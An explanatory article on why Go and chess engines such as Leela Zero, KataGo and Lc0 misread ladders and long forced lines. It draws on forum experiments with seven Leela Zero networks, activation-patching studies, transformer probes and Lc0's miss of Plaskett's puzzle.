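In a life-and-death problem, the player must work out whether a group can be permanently saved from capture. It usually can if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The move sequences in these problems may be as long as those in a ladder, and they branch more.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that prove their answers. These programs use a network to choose which moves to try first, but they accept a group as safe only if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. They then work backwards until they have an answer to every reply that matters.

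Proving a position is hard because the opponent can reply anywhere on the board. For each proved position, the solver records a relevance zone, the set of points on which the proof depends. Opposing moves outside the zone don't affect the proof, so the solver can skip them. The best version also stores the stone patterns inside these zones in a table. When a proved pattern recurs, the solver reuses the result, whatever the rest of the board looks like. An ordinary engine's search has no equivalent of this for ladders.

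Shih and colleagues tested the method on 106 problems from a dictionary by the professional Cho Chikun, allowing five minutes for each on a single graphics card. The version with the pattern table solved 83. A version whose table matched only whole boards solved 68, and an older method that needed a person to mark the search area had solved 11. In two problems, the solver's first move differed from the book's. One saves the group but with less territory, which is a failure by the book's standard, and the other is a valid alternative that is not in the book.

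The network that guided these searches could be badly wrong. In one problem, Black wins by letting White capture several stones and then capturing White's stones in the space left behind. At one point in this sequence, the network gave White a value of 0.99, although Black wins by force. Shih and colleagues suspect that the pattern was too rare in its training games. The solver still completed the proof after 46,557 positions. The network had only five blocks, so its errors are a poor guide to KataGo's.

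The 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, has no comparable proof. It fills the whole board, the goal is to get the best score, and the effects of early choices may appear 100 moves later. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post about KataGo, earlier engines failed almost completely on the problem, as did KataGo's own network from that June, and they missed key moves that people had already found. People had not settled the problem either, despite many person-years of study.

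KataGo then trained on it for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from positions in its known variations, and the rest were ordinary games. KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves. The best known human line had Black winning by three points, but KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two. In some variations it still needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on a move, and its estimates sometimes changed greatly as play continued. In 2025, Shih and colleagues still described AlphaZero-like programs' attempts at the problem as inconclusive.

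## Seven Leela Zero networks tested on the same ladder

Most complaints about Leela Zero's ladders recorded only the move it played. In January 2020, xela's forum thread *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* (2020) introduced a modified version of the program that logs every playout in order, with the move taken at each step, the runner-up, and the numbers used to choose between them. In early March, xela ran this version on the ladder diagrammed in the previous section.

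The test covers seven of the numbered networks from Leela Zero's training. Numbers 45 and 57 have 5 blocks, number 91 has 6, number 116 has 10, number 157 has 15, number 173 has 20 and number 258 has 40. Each got 2,000 playouts per position. xela expected the small networks to play out almost the whole ladder in the search, and the networks with 20 or 40 blocks to recognise its outcome without playing it out that far.

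The later networks are much stronger players. Number 45 came after 1.5 million self-play games and could already challenge strong amateurs. In *LZ's progression*, Vargo matched number 157 against number 200, which has 40 blocks, with five minutes per side for each game. Number 200 won 17 to 3.

### Two boards, each seen from both sides

The ladder starts in the lower left, where White can atari the black stone on F4 by playing G4. On the first board, White has stones on P17 and R16 in the upper right, and the ladder works. On the second board, Black has stones on Q16 and R17, and the ladder fails because the fleeing group connects to Q16 on move 42.

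xela put two questions to each network on each board, one with White to move before G4 and one with Black to move after it. If the ladder works, White must play G4, and Black should then abandon the stone and play elsewhere. If the ladder is broken, G4 is a mistake. White's best move is probably H3, though C3, C6 and a few others are acceptable, and if White plays G4 anyway, Black must run to F5.

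The position is close to real play. Bill Spight, another forum member, found the corner in two professional games, from 1941 and 2001. In both, White gave atari at G4, Black played elsewhere, and White captured the stone. xela had added a white stone on F2 and a black one on D2 because without them Leela Zero kept trying F2 as a forcing move in the middle of the ladder, which made the logs hard to follow. The extra stones did not seem to change the overall results.

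### Which networks took the ladder breaker into account

Networks 57, 91 and 258 answered all four questions correctly. Network 45 was wrong for both sides when the ladder worked and right for both when it was broken. Networks 116, 157 and 173 did the reverse. In the thread, xela tabulated the figures for three of the questions. For the fourth, in which Black has to run from the broken ladder, the posts contain only the verdicts, and the figures are in an attached log.

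Number 45 therefore chose the same moves whatever was in the upper right. As White it played C3 instead of chasing, and as Black it ran. Those moves would be right if ladders always failed, so its success with the broken ladder isn't evidence that it read the ladder. The three medium-sized networks also chose the same moves on both boards, but theirs would be right only if ladders always worked. This matches Uberdude's memory of Leela Zero from around network 157.

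The figures for the working ladder are below. The column for F5 shows how strongly each policy suggested that Black should run after G4.

| Network | Prior of G4 | White's choice | Prior of F5 | Playouts on F5 | Black's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 28% | C3 | 60% | 1,977 | F5 |
| 57 | 54% | G4 | 31% | 66 | Q16 |
| 91 | 53% | G4 | 59% | 189 | R15 |
| 116 | 50% | G4 | 19% | 64 | R15 |
| 157 | 88% | G4 | 1% | 14 | O3 |
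| 173 | 78% | G4 | 5% | 29 | O3 |
| 258 | 97% | G4 | not given | 0 | R15 |

Networks 57, 91 and 116 searched Black's escape through to the capture before rejecting it. Networks 157 and 173 searched a few steps ahead, where their value output already favoured White. Network 258 didn't search the escape at all. Several networks chose Q16 or R15 for Black. Both points lie in the ladder's path, so a black stone on either threatens to make the escape work.

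On the board with the broken ladder, White to move should avoid G4.

| Network | Blocks | Prior of G4 | Playouts on G4 | Move chosen | Prior of chosen move | Playouts on chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | C3 | 27% | 1,699 |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | C3 | 3% | 1,242 |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | C6 | 13% | 894 |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | G4 | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | G4 | 93% | 1,983 |
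| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | G4 | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | H3 | 28% | 1,780 |

For the first six networks, the policy's prior for G4 differs by at most five percentage points between the board where the ladder works and the one where it doesn't. For number 258, the prior is 97% on one board and 3% on the other.

So numbers 57 and 91 did better than the medium-sized networks only because of their searches. On the board with the working ladder, their policies gave Black's escape priors of 31% and 59%, much higher than those of numbers 116, 157 and 173. If these priors were similar on the board with the broken ladder, a search that tried G4 would soon have found the escape and followed it to the end. Number 57 needed a little over 500 playouts before C3 overtook G4.

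Halfway through the thread, xela concluded that the policy "overrides everything else" and that correcting it takes a massive number of playouts. Network 57 is a counterexample. It gave C3 a prior of only 3%, but C3 still received 1,242 of the 2,000 playouts because the search found a flaw in the move with the highest prior. Being a move at the root helped C3, since all 2,000 playouts pass through the root.

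### Network 116 stops halfway up the ladder

xela followed number 116's search on the broken ladder in detail. After White's G4, the policy gave Black's moves these priors: 40% for an invasion of the lower right corner, 31% for an invasion of the upper left, and 6% for the escape at F5. In the line that the search ended up preferring, Black invaded the upper left and left the stone on F4 in atari. G4 then looks excellent for White, who has threatened a stone and lost nothing.

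The search ran 34 playouts on the escape and followed the ladder to White's stone on M9, the 21st move, where the network put White's chances at 79%. Black connects to Q16 on move 42, so the search stopped exactly halfway to the connection.

Each playout adds one position, and the line from F5 to M9 contains 20, so at least 20 of the 34 playouts must have gone into the ladder. Another 21 playouts along the same line, about 1% of the budget, would have reached the connection. They would probably not have changed White's choice at once, because a few good results at the end of a line raise the average only slowly. But the network would have evaluated a position in which Black had visibly escaped.

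The policy gave the escape a low prior, so the search tried it late and seldom. The value output then rated the half-finished ladder as good for White, so the search had no reason to give the escape more playouts. If either output had been better, the other error might not have mattered. A value output that reflected the effect of Q16 at move 21 would have raised the escape's average. With a prior as high as number 91's, the search would probably have kept following the ladder despite the bad evaluations.

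Oddly, the network gave running a low prior but followed the ladder for 20 moves once it had started. xela noticed the same thing on the other board, where even after a first step with a low prior, the next steps often had the highest prior in their positions, and the search looked at nothing else. xela suspects that this comes from the training games. A network of some strength rarely starts running in a hopeless ladder, so continuing was right in most of the games where it did start. If so, the policy has learned when to continue a ladder mostly from ladders that were worth starting.

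xela calls number 116's state a local maximum, meaning that it is better than anything nearby but not the best possible. The policy had become sharp enough to discard unpromising moves quickly, which saves playouts in most positions, without becoming good enough to notice a ladder breaker. The less selective networks 57 and 91 wasted more playouts, and here some of that waste went into the one line that mattered. The explanation fits the figures for numbers 157 and 173, whose priors for G4 were higher still. However, xela posted a step-by-step account only for number 116, and says of the other two just that they read a few steps and stopped.

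### How the smallest network gets lost

Network 45 failed on the board where the ladder works, passing up a capture. The policy did not cause this error, since it gave G4 the highest prior of White's moves, 28%, and the search examined that move first.

In the ladder, after White's G4, Black's F5, White's F6 and Black's G5, White has to play H5. The search tried H5, but then it also used playouts on G6, which gives atari from the wrong side and lets Black escape. Because the search explored wrong moves like this at several steps, the 219 playouts given to G4 were not enough to reach the end of the ladder.

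The value output didn't make up for this. Directly after G4, it gave White only a 37% chance of winning. Playout 236 reached the ladder's 33rd move, with Black close to capture, and the estimate was still only 47%. The search did not return to the ladder after that. It chose C3, a line in which White takes the corner and lets the stone on F4 escape, and estimated White's winning chances at 43%, against 39% for G4.

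More search hardly helped. xela ran network number 45 for a million playouts on this board, which took less than ten minutes because the network is so small.

| White's move | Winning chances after 2,000 playouts | Playouts out of a million | Winning chances after a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 43% | 967,909 | 37.5% |
| G4 | 39% | 13,831 | 35.4% |

Under the PUCT rule, a small difference in value is enough to leave a move with this few playouts. G4 began with the highest prior on the board, but it trailed by about two percentage points in value and got only 1.4% of the playouts. Those 13,831 playouts did not show that the ladder works, or at least not often enough to raise the average. Consistent with this, the network playing Black put 1,977 of its 2,000 playouts into the escape, so it rated a hopeless run as Black's best move.

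Networks 45 and 116 failed in almost opposite ways. With number 45, the search examined the right moves but also many bad ones, and the value output did little to steer it toward the line that works. The search with number 116 was efficient, but it stopped following a line that the network had evaluated wrongly and with high confidence.

The success of network number 91 shows how much search can correct a policy when the right move's prior is not too low. After G4 and F5, White has to play F6. Number 91's policy gave F6 a prior of 13%, behind E7 with 32% and D7 with 26%. After a few playouts, the search found that neither alternative achieved anything, and F6 then received 255 playouts.

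Its value output made a worse mistake at the top of the ladder. On move 44 Black attacks a white stone, although White can now capture the entire fleeing group of 22 stones by playing R15. The network still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After four playouts, the search had found the capture and Black's chance fell to 17%. With the capture on the board, the network gave White 100%.

### Three tries in 1.3 million playouts

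A few hours after the first post, ez4u, a 6-dan amateur in Tokyo, used the newer network 266 to give a counterexample to xela's suggestion that a large enough network might solve the problem. Network 258 had seemed to support that suggestion.

ez4u began on the board with the working ladder. Network 266 chose G4 for White immediately, and in the first 100,000 playouts after that the search never tried Black's escape. This did no harm, because the escape fails. Then ez4u gave Black a stone on P15. It stands on the diagonal where White's pursuing stones have to go, and Black's run would connect to it on move 38. The escape now works.

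White can deal with this by capturing the stone on F4 immediately with a move at F5. For a while the search alternated between this capture and Q14, a move beside the new black stone. From about 100,000 playouts on, it clearly favored Q14, which does not repair the ladder. ez4u let the program run to 1.3 million playouts and then looked at the lines it had examined after Q14. In nearly all of them, Black answered locally, in the upper right. Only three playouts had tried Black's escape at F5.

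When ez4u put the escape on the board, Leela Zero was reading the ladder within 2,000 playouts, and its estimate of White's chances fell. The network and the search could therefore handle this ladder when it began at the root, but they almost never explored it when it began two moves deeper.

ez4u did not report the prior of the escape, but it must have been tiny. Under the assumptions of the PUCT table in the first section, a move that gets its third playout at around 1.3 million total playouts has a prior of about 0.0005. Leela Zero's settings and move values probably differed from those assumptions, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

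ez4u then gave the same position to KataGo 1.3.3 with a 15-block network. It handled the position correctly in 252 playouts, of which it spent three on Q14. Size can't explain the difference, as KataGo's network was the smaller one. The ladder input probably does, because it would register at once that the stone on P15 had broken the ladder. One position does not make a fair match between two engines, though, and sunshower's later example shows that the input doesn't cover everything.

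The search can also overlook lines that are not ladders. *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* includes a position from an 1861 game in which network 258 chose B5 for Black. When G3 was played instead, the same network gave Black a 46% chance of winning, against 41% for B5, but G3 had received only 43 of 10,000 playouts. This seems to be partly because, in one important line after G3, Black has a strong seventh move at B1 that had a prior of about 1% and was never searched.

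When xela ran the same program with ELF's network, the search spent 994 playouts on B1 and examined only G3 from playout 4,319 onwards. Network 258 may need half a million playouts to choose G3, depending on the random numbers in the search. This example is less clear-cut than the ladder, because KataGo rated both moves as winning when xela removed White's compensation, which the players of 1861 did not use. xela also warned that the overlooked move was only part of the explanation.

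### How much weight the test can bear

xela ran 28 tests, one for each combination of network and question, all with the same ladder in the same corner. The broken ladder had one arrangement of stones in the upper right. The two boards also differ in places that have nothing to do with the ladder: on the first Black holds D16 and Q4, and on the second White does. Some of the difference in a network's answers could come from there, although number 258's swing from 97% to 3% is too large for that to be a likely explanation.

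Single runs are noisy as well. Leela Zero turns or mirrors the board at random before each evaluation, and its networks don't give identical outputs for all eight orientations. For one position in *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, the prior of one move ranged from 33% to 65% depending on the orientation, and the estimated winning chances from 62% to 80%. If the search uses several processor threads, the order in which they run also changes the result. ez4u ran the same analysis six times with network 258, at 340 to 400 playouts, and got clearly different distributions. xela expected such differences to even out after a few thousand playouts, but knew of no rigorous proof for searches that use a network.

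The random orientation may explain a discrepancy in the ladder test. On the board with the working ladder, xela puts number 116's prior for Black's escape at around 1% in one post and at 19% in another, without explaining the difference. This makes number 116's failure on the broken ladder the least certain of the three, because a search that started with a higher prior for the escape might have read the ladder to the end. Numbers 157 and 173 gave G4 more than 97% of their playouts, so small changes are less likely to overturn their results.

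The test also cannot separate the effect of a network's size from that of its training, because the later networks had more of both. The exception is numbers 45 and 57, which have five blocks each. Number 45 answered as if every ladder failed, while number 57 got all four questions right, so further training made the difference. The difference between numbers 173 and 258 could have come from the training, the extra 20 blocks or both.

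Uberdude raised a more specific doubt about number 258. Its policy may have learned only that a black stone in the upper right corner is good for Black when a ladder starts in the lower left, a very common arrangement, without following the ladder across the board. Uberdude proposed moving the breaking stones left one point at a time to see whether the network's answer changed when they no longer broke the ladder. By the rule of six, the ladder should remain broken after one step and work after two, so a network that tracks the path should change its answer sharply at the second step. xela promised to try this, but the thread ends without a result.

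ez4u's example gives the doubt some support. The stone on P15 stands on the same diagonal as Q16, one point nearer to the ladder, and network 266 all but ignored the escape it made possible. But that position also had two white stones in the corner, and the escape came up two moves into the search, so it is not a clean version of Uberdude's test. Evidence from more varied positions points the other way. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, compared 50 pairs of boards on which the ladder's starting point, its length and the position of the breaker varied. A 40-block Leela Zero network gave the attacker's next move in the ladder an average prior of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one.

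## What a network can see of a ladder without search

Of the seven Leela Zero networks that xela tested, only number 258 sharply changed its prior for G4 when the ladder was broken. It needed only a single pass through its 40 blocks, before any search. The smaller networks may have been too shallow for information about the distant stone to reach the start of the ladder.

### How far information travels in a convolutional network

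A convolutional layer in Leela Zero computes the new numbers for each point from the three-by-three square around it, so information moves one point per layer in any direction, including diagonally. Each block contains two such layers and moves information two points. Opposite edges of the board are 18 steps apart, so nine blocks are enough to cross it. Another convolutional layer before the first block adds one more step.

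In xela's position, the ladder breaker on Q16 stands 12 rows above G4. The opening layer and five blocks can carry information only 11 rows, so the numbers they compute for G4 in networks 45 and 57 cannot depend on the breaker. A sixth block extends the reach to 13 rows, so in network 91 the information arrives with almost no layers left to use it. The breaker could still affect G4 through the last layer of the policy, which draws on the whole board. But Du, who examined a 40-block network, found that this layer mostly copies each point's own numbers. Distance may well explain why the priors of the three smallest networks hardly changed.

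Limited reach cannot explain the failures of networks 116, 157 and 173, whose 10, 15 and 20 blocks are enough to span 21, 31 and 41 points. Network 116 misjudged the ladder even at close range. When its search stopped at M9, the breaker was only seven rows away, which three blocks can cover, but the network still gave White a 79% chance.

These networks also have enough layers to judge a ladder without playing it out move by move. A ladder advances one point diagonally every four moves, so information travels as far in one block as the ladder does in eight moves. A network could apply something like the rule of six by passing a signal down the diagonal strip that records whose stone comes first. Six blocks would carry the signal from Q16 to G4, and a few more could combine it with the shape of the ladder. A 20-block network has enough blocks for this, but it has to learn the method in training.

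In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that the local view of convolutional layers was one of the first things to improve in KataGo. Wu tried a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board within a single layer, and it made the network much stronger. The mechanism helps with questions such as who is ahead, but it probably helps less with ladders, because their outcome depends on exactly where a stone stands and a summary of the whole board loses much of that detail.

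### One channel in Leela Zero's 40-block network

In all of Du's 50 pairs of boards, Black is the attacker and has the move. The mean logarithm of the network's prior for continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. These means correspond to the priors of about 40% and 3% mentioned earlier. They don't show how many of the 50 pairs the network got wrong.

To find out which parts of the network cause this drop, Du used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's intermediate results with those from another position. It works as follows:

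1. Run the network on the board without a breaker and note the log probability of the ladder move.
2. Run it on the board with the breaker, note the log probability again, and save the intermediate numbers.
3. Run the first board once more, but overwrite the numbers in one chosen place with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and read off the new log probability.

The effect of the patch is the share of the original drop that it reproduces:

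effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

An effect of 0% means the chosen place doesn't matter for this judgement, and 100% means the network treats the open ladder as if the breaker were there.

Each block in this network outputs 256 channels, and each channel has one number for every point on the board. Patching channel 118 alone, in the first five blocks, had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the mean values above, an effect of this size lowers the prior of a working ladder from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch changes 1,805 numbers, around 0.4% of what these five blocks output. Channel 244 had the next largest effect, at 15.7%.

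The signal also appears about as early as it can. In Du's example, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and the two versions of channel 118 differ strongly by the fifth. But when Du fed each block's output directly into the policy head to see what the network would play if it stopped there, the resulting policy did not resemble the final one until after the thirtieth block.

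Channel 118 seems to mark stones that would break a ladder if there were one, which is narrower than Du's claim that the network more or less records its judgement of the ladder there. In another test, Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, and the policy changed completely while the channel stayed nearly the same. Some other part of the network has to recognise the ladder and combine that with the information in channel 118, and Du did not identify it.

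It is also unclear how the network computes the channel. Du traced its formation to 154 combinations of block and channel in the first four blocks, which together reproduced only 31.5% of the drop. The network may contain a simple diagonal-following rule, but nobody has extracted it.

Channel 118 covers only one of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run. The rules of Go don't change when the board is rotated, but a convolutional network has to learn each orientation separately. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H, who worked with Du on this part, found that the other directions appear to have similar indicators, also early in the network. The policy handles all four directions about equally well.

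Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much worse at judging ladders that started shorter or longer. The gap between 40% and 3% was therefore measured on the ladders the network judges best. Du suspects that long ladders are too rare in the training games, since players seldom play them out. This fits Facebook AI's idea that an engine needs extra training for each extra length. The tests are not quite the same, however, because starting length counts the part of the ladder already on the board, and a ladder that starts longer has less of its path left to run.

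### Adding transformer blocks

If convolution makes ladders hard to learn, a network with a different kind of layer should do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024, revised 2025) with ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. A transformer block keeps a list of numbers for each point on the board. It computes a weight for each pair of points, then gives each point a weighted sum of information from all the others. A stone at the far end of a diagonal can therefore influence the start of a ladder in one step.

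Ju and colleagues first used the 9×9 board to look for a good arrangement of convolutional blocks (R in the table) and transformer blocks (T). They trained each network on a million self-play games and then matched it against four KataGo networks over 2,000 games, with two seconds a move. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Order of blocks | Win rate |
|---|---|
| TTTTTT | 39.9% |
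| TRRRRT | 43.9% |
| RRRTRT | 49.1% |
| RRRRRR | 54.6% |
| RRRRRT | 56.0% |
| RRTRRT | 60.8% |

The pure transformer was the weakest of these six. Ju and colleagues think that a network must pick up local shapes, which convolution does well, before it can relate distant parts of the board. RRRTRT and RRTRRT contain the same blocks but differ by almost 12 points, so either the order of the blocks matters a great deal or the results vary that much from one training run to the next.

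For the full board, they compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a mixed network whose blocks followed the sequence RRRTRRTRRT. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server instead of using self-play. The mixed network won 60.9% of its games against four small KataGo networks, and the convolutional network won 53.6%.

The ladder test used a probe, a small extra output that researchers train to read a particular fact from a finished network. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and attached a "ladder head" with a target of 1 if the fleeing group escapes and −1 if it doesn't. They trained only the head, using about 1.66 million ladders from Tygem games, and tested it on 166,500 others. Half of the ladders succeeded and half failed, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. An output above 0.5 counted as a prediction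 of escape and one below −0.5 as a prediction of capture. Anything in between counted as "unknown" and was scored as wrong.

The head scored 59.15% on the convolutional network and 80.01% on the mixed one.

The rule for "unknown" makes the first figure hard to compare with a coin toss, though it looks only barely better than one. A head with no useful information may well settle near 0, the average of the two targets, and score close to 0%. If a quarter of the convolutional network's outputs fell in the middle range, 79% of the remaining answers would have been right. Ju and colleagues don't give the share of "unknown" outputs, so some of the 21-point difference could come from how often each network's output was "unknown" rather than from what it encodes about ladders.

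The test also has no control with an untrained network, which would show how much the head can learn on its own from 1.66 million examples, and a probe can find information that the policy never uses. Still, both networks went through the same procedure, and the gap is far larger than the sampling error of about 0.2 points. The mixed network's advantage is that it can combine information from both ends of the ladder early and has several blocks left to process the result. Both networks can reach the breaker, since ten convolutional blocks are just enough to span the board.

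Ju and colleagues also show a position in which three black stones can escape by running towards a fourth. The weights of one transformer block concentrate on exactly these four stones. This is a selected example, but it shows the kind of long-distance link that a ladder requires. The same network also made fewer errors with loops of stones.

The result is weak evidence about large self-play networks, because these two had ten blocks each and learned from human players, who usually avoid starting ladders that don't work. Even the better network misjudged or left undecided one ladder in five, although a short conventional program such as KataGo's ladder code can resolve them by reading out the moves.

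### Learned look-ahead in Lc0's network

Chess has nothing quite like a ladder, but researchers have examined whether Lc0's network anticipates future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer transformer with search switched off. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could examine the lists for the squares that future moves would use.

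They chose about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to mate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until the third half-move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but barely affected the weaker one. They then copied the strong network's activations for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. In layer 10, copying the square of the third half-move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%.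 The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the changed square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that carries this information back to the first move. Each layer has 24 such heads, which compute the weights between squares. Setting just one of this head's 4,096 weights to zero, the one linking the third half-move's square to the first's, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the third half-move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the move itself.

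This is good evidence that the network uses information about a later move when it chooses the current one. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary games. The puzzles are hard, and the network solves all of them. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how the same network handles moves further ahead. The fifth half-move still influenced the network's choice in most types of puzzle, but traces of the seventh were faint, and Cruz puts the limit of its look-ahead at about seven half-moves. The strength of the effect depended on the pattern of squares involved. In a separate set of 609 puzzles with two good first moves, the network represented both continuations.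 When Cruz disturbed the later square of one line, the network often shifted towards the other line.

A line of seven half-moves is much shorter than a 42-move ladder, though the two numbers come from different games and different kinds of network. In chess, search has to find anything beyond the network's range.

The network can also find a winning move in an intermediate layer and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek fed each layer's output into the policy head, much as Du had done with Leela Zero, and looked for puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the solution first but the final output didn't. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten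 puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

With 15 layers, some layer might find the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. They found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. In 63% of cases, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final calculation in the last layer displaced it.

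The network mostly replaced aggressive moves with quiet ones, and 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They tested this by shifting the activations in its second-to-last layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the policy. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more of 10,000 general puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

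So a preference that helps the network in most games also makes it miss some forced wins. This should do only limited damage to the full engine. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one, so a search that tries the correct move once will usually find that it is good. In one mate in two, the correct move still had a prior of 5.8%, and by the earlier PUCT arithmetic such a move gets its first playout within a few dozen. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with search, it solved the forgotten puzzles, but it needed more playouts than it would have with the policy of the second-to-last layer.

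### A procedure or many approximations

Du found that Leela Zero's handling of ladders is closer to a set of approximations, which work on common ladders and fail on unusual ones, than to a general procedure that works equally well at any length and anywhere on the board. The network has separate machinery for each ladder direction, and its accuracy drops outside a narrow range of starting lengths. It has not just memorised whole boards, however, since one channel accounts for most of the effect across 50 different pairs.

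The chess results point more towards a procedure. Cruz found that the attention head described above links the first half-move to the third, the third to the fifth, and the fifth to the seventh in much the same way, which looks like a reusable step. But this head matters most when the line ends in checkmate. Another head is more active in other positions, and some patterns of squares hardly involve either head. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

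The two descriptions may be compatible. A component can perform one step correctly in thousands of positions and still be useless for a line of forty moves, because the network has a fixed number of layers in which to repeat it. A sharper test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train a network on data without any long ladders and see whether it can still judge them.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says he thinks networks learn patterns that are mostly right but fail in rare cases. Networks also seem to need many varied examples to learn a concept that people can often grasp from a few, according to Wu. If so, a network would keep improving on the kinds of ladder it meets in training but never become fully reliable on the rest.

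### Transformer networks in current engines

Lc0 switched to transformers first. According to the developers' *Lc0 Blog Post*, the first transformer, BT1, was only about as strong as their best convolutional network. The gains came from later changes. BT2 added a module that made the network play as if it were 50% larger while slowing it by 10%, BT3 added more attention heads and a new input layer, and BT4 doubled the size. So in Lc0, as in the 9×9 experiments by Ju and colleagues, replacing convolution was not enough by itself. The network with the forgotten puzzles was already a transformer.

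KataGo's first official release with transformer support came out on 29 July 2026. On 25 August, the developers announced that the first transformers had joined the main training run and that self-play was about to switch to them. A transformer is now the run's strongest reliably rated network. In September, the developers said that training problems were probably holding these networks back and that they were experimenting with fixes.

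The ratings don't measure how well the networks handle ladders, and KataGo's updates give no error rates for them. If the new networks receive the same ladder input as the old ones, plain ladders would not test the transformer. A more informative test would use positions that the input does not resolve, such as the one sunshower reported, where a player can first prepare a ladder breaker with a threat elsewhere.

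Another weakness gives reason for caution about transformers. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a Go engine with a transformer in place of convolutional layers, estimated to be just short of superhuman at 32,768 playouts a move, that still lost to the cyclic attack. The best evidence that transformers help with ladders remains the probe by Ju and colleagues on two small networks. A direct answer would require testing a large self-play transformer without ladder input on ladders of many lengths, first without search and then at several playout budgets.

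## Forced wins and refutations that Lc0 has missed

The forced lines that Lc0 overlooks often contain a sacrifice, a move that gives up material for a later gain. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found a sacrifice in 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of those the network solved. These figures are for the network alone, but Lc0 has also missed sacrifices after millions of playouts.

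### How a sacrifice lowers its own average

Chess notation gives the piece and the square it moves to, with K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight. Pawns have no letter. An "x" marks a capture, a "+" marks a check, and three dots after the move number mark a move by Black.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, show a sacrifice that Lc0 finds almost at once. White plays Qg8+, a rook takes the queen, and Nf7 is mate. The policy gives an immediate Nf7 a prior of 61% and Qg8+ only 16%. However, the value output for the position after Qg8+ is 0.59 for White, so the sacrifice scores well from its first playout, and the search finds the mate after 15 playouts.

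If the mate is further away, say ten moves, the value output may mostly reflect the sacrificed piece. Playouts that stop before the mate then lower the sacrifice's average value, and the search turns to other moves. The same can happen at each later move in the line, since those moves may look just as bad. Stockfish also has to search to the end of the line, but it doesn't average its evaluations, so the earlier estimates no longer count once it finds the mate.

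### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created this problem in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. The original has a flaw that lets Black escape mate, though White still wins. Placing a black knight on h8 instead of g5 fixes the flaw and gives White a forced mate in 15 moves.

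In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the repaired version to Lc0 and Stockfish 14, but they do not name the Lc0 network. The solution begins 1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 3.Bc2+. The bishop check lets the black king take the knight on h5, and White promotes a pawn only after that.

After 60 million playouts, Lc0 had not found the mate. Nxe3, which had a prior of 15.8%, received 92.5% of the playouts, and the winning Nf6+, which had a prior of 7.4%, received 7.4%. Lc0 evaluated the position after Nf6+ as the equivalent of 5.6 pawns worse for White. Its predicted line from there follows the solution for two moves, then promotes the pawn instead of playing the sacrifice Bc2+. Maharaj and colleagues name a promotion to a rook as Lc0's best move, which is puzzling because Lc0 normally plays the move with the most playouts, and that was Nxe3.

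The first move's prior can't fully explain the miss, since the search still gave Nf6+ 4.4 million of its 60 million playouts (7.4%). When the researchers played Nf6+ for Lc0, it found the mate after 5.5 million playouts, about a quarter more. A somewhat longer first search might therefore have found the mate too, though the average for Nf6+ would still have had to rise before Lc0 chose it.

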